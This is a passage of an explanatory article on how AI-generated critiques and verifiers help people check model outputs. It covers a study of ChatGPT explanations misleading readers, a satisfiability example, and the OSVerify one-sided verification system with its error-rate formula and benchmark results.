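The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict inside it, so a group that saw only "ChatGPT says this is false" might have been misled just as often. The explanation sometimes also helped people catch the error in a way that a bare score could not. Among participants who judged correctly despite a wrong explanation, the most common reason, at 40.7%, was that ChatGPT contradicted itself. In one case, it said it was false that a man had died in Massachusetts and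 been buried in New York, then gave facts that confirmed both.

Newer models are right more often than GPT-3.5, which should raise average accuracy. But their wrong explanations may also contain fewer contradictions, and readers would then lose their best clue that an explanation is wrong.

### Why checking a fault can be easier than finding one

Some puzzles clearly show the difference between checking an error and finding one. In one that Saunders and colleagues used to train critics, the model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. A sample critique identifies the clause "not g, or f, or a" as unsatisfied. The answer had set g to true and both f and a to false, so none of the three alternatives holds. A reader can confirm that the answer is wrong by looking up only those three values.

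Without the critique, the reader might have to test every clause. If the formula has 20 clauses and exactly one fails, finding it takes about ten checks on average. Confirming that an answer is right always takes all 20 checks, because knowing that one clause holds doesn't show that the others do.

Readers can check an error that a critique points out in a long proof more easily than they can find it themselves, unless the critique is vague or requires specialist knowledge. Contractors in the CriticGPT project agreed less about which critiques were better when they had no description of a known bug to compare the critiques with.

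In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared how well a language model, gpt-oss-120b, judges whole solutions to research-level problems with how well it judges individual proposed faults. Its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one, was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for proposed faults.

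The two numbers come from different sets of items, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, labeled which proposed faults were serious. The numbers support the idea that checking is easier for models, but people may not gain by the same amount.

### One-sided verification and scarce experts

Nie and colleagues, at Stanford, note that models can write far more candidate proofs than experts can read, and that very few of those for hard open problems will be valid. A verifier should therefore almost never discard a valid proof, and should reject as many invalid ones as it can within that limit. Experts then read only the proofs that pass.

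Let p be the share of candidates that are valid, TNR the share of invalid ones that the verifier rejects, and FNR the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. The number of proofs an expert has to read for each valid one is

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}{p(1-\text{FNR})}$$

If 5% of candidate proofs are valid and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of those, an expert who reads only the accepted proofs will read an average of 13.8 for each valid one when the verifier catches 35.9% of invalid proofs (its true negative rate, or TNR). At a TNR of 58.0%, the expert will read 9.4.

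Their system, OSVerify, separates searching for faults from checking them. A proposer reads the whole solution, then takes it again in halves and quarters, and looks for faults at each level. It has to be specific about every fault. For the earlier example, in which a solution to 3(x − 4) = 18 begins with 3x − 4 = 18, the main parts of a report might be:

- **Location:** the quoted line "3x − 4 = 18".
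- **Issue:** the 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket, so the left side should be 3x − 12.
- **Impact:** the later lines depend on this equation, so the final answer is 22/3 when it should be 10.

The report also names a type of error and restates the challenged claim, which makes it harder to attack a claim that isn't in the solution. The proposer is told to leave out typos and routine gaps that a competent reader could fill.

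A validator then checks each report against the full solution 16 times, each time labeling the fault as unreal, minor or substantial. The solution's rejection score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any one fault receives. If three reported faults get 2, 5 and 15 "substantial" votes, the score is 15/16. Whether a gap is substantial depends on the standard, since a proof sketch may omit an argument that an olympiad solution needs.

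The table shows the share of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected when it could wrongly reject at most 5% of valid ones. The vote uses 16 separate judgements of the whole solution:

| Test set | Invalid and valid solutions | Vote | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (competition) | 58 and 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 163 and 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
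| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 59 and 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVerify leaves experts with 46% fewer invalid solutions than the vote does. The reduction is 57% after reinforcement learning trains the validator to distinguish serious faults from minor or nonexistent ones. With GPT-5-mini as the verifier, the reduction without training is smaller, about 35%, because the vote was already strong on Hard2Verify.

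The test sets contain so few valid solutions that a 5% limit on wrong rejections allows only one or two. Nie and colleagues also chose the cut-offs on the test solutions themselves, which inflates the results of every method that has a cut-off. OSVerify still did well on Putnam100 with cut-offs chosen on other solutions, rejecting 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones.

The saving in experts' time is an estimate from these rejection rates, since no experts took part in a timed comparison. The estimate assumes that every proof that passes takes experts the same amount of work. The fault reports save time mainly because another model reads them, so the benchmark results don't show that the reports help people.

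The project's case studies come closer to that. With stronger closed models, OSVerify reported mistakes in each of 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The corrections didn't change the papers' main conclusions. This shows that experts can use such reports, but Nie and colleagues don't say how many false objections the experts had to read or how long the checking took.

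### A faulty solution with no fault to inspect

A wrong rejection is easier for an expert to catch than a wrong acceptance because it comes with a specific objection to check. If a verifier rejects a sound proof and quotes line 12, the expert can read line 12, see that it holds, and overrule the verdict. If the verifier accepts a flawed proof, the expert has to search the whole proof for the error, and the approval may make them search less carefully.

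Verifiers often accept invalid solutions to hard problems. The trained version of OSVerify still passed about 38% of the invalid solutions in FirstProof-Eval (roughly 22 of 59), and the models in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* also accepted many invalid proofs. A remark such as "each step follows from the last" gives a reader very little to check.

Developers could show experts the objections that the validator considered but dismissed. The experts would then know where the argument looked weakest, even if the proof passed. Saunders and colleagues did something similar by having their model write critiques even of answers that might be perfect. But experts would then have to spend time on more false objections, when the system is meant to save them time.

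### Annotators, developers and end users

The evidence that critiques help is strongest for annotators. They are paid to look for faults, can spend nearly an hour on one program, and can edit or delete what the critic writes. A second annotator can also catch some of the first one's mistakes, much as the meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 catches some of the verifier's.

Neither OpenAI study tests whether critiques help developers find out why a verifier gives bad verdicts, which is a different task from finding errors. A contractor who confirms that a bug exists learns something about the code, but little about what caused the critic to report it.

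End users are usually the least able to catch errors. The crowdworkers in the study by Si and colleagues had a minute or two, often knew nothing about the subject, and had no colleague to check their answer. A student who relies on a verifier's explanation is probably more like them than like a code reviewer, although algebra is easier to check than trivia in one way, since the student can redo the calculation without looking anything up.

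Experts can also write the critique. *CO-FACTCHECKER* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a fact-checker reads a model's reasoning steps and comments on them in ordinary language. An editing module removes or rewrites the faulty steps, and the model continues from the corrected version. Human evaluators preferred this to correcting the model through a conversation, and found the resulting reasoning easier to interpret. The study compared ways of correcting a model, so it can't show whether visible steps help people notice more errors.

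### Step scores against step explanations

None of these studies directly compares step scores with step explanations. Saunders and colleagues come closest, since their labelers saw critiques and scores together, but no group saw the scores alone.

Their work on models gives a reason to include such a group. They compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could point out the flaw. The gap between these abilities showed no clear sign of closing as models grew. A person may therefore be able to tell from a model's score that an answer is flawed even when the model's critique doesn't identify the flaw.

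Many students would find the bracket mistake without an explanation if a display used step scores to mark 3x − 4 = 18 in red. A fair test would therefore use the same verifier for two groups, showing one the full explanation and the other only the marked step. It would also need to include correct steps that the verifier rejects and incorrect steps that it accepts, because Si and colleagues found the most harm when the model was wrong.
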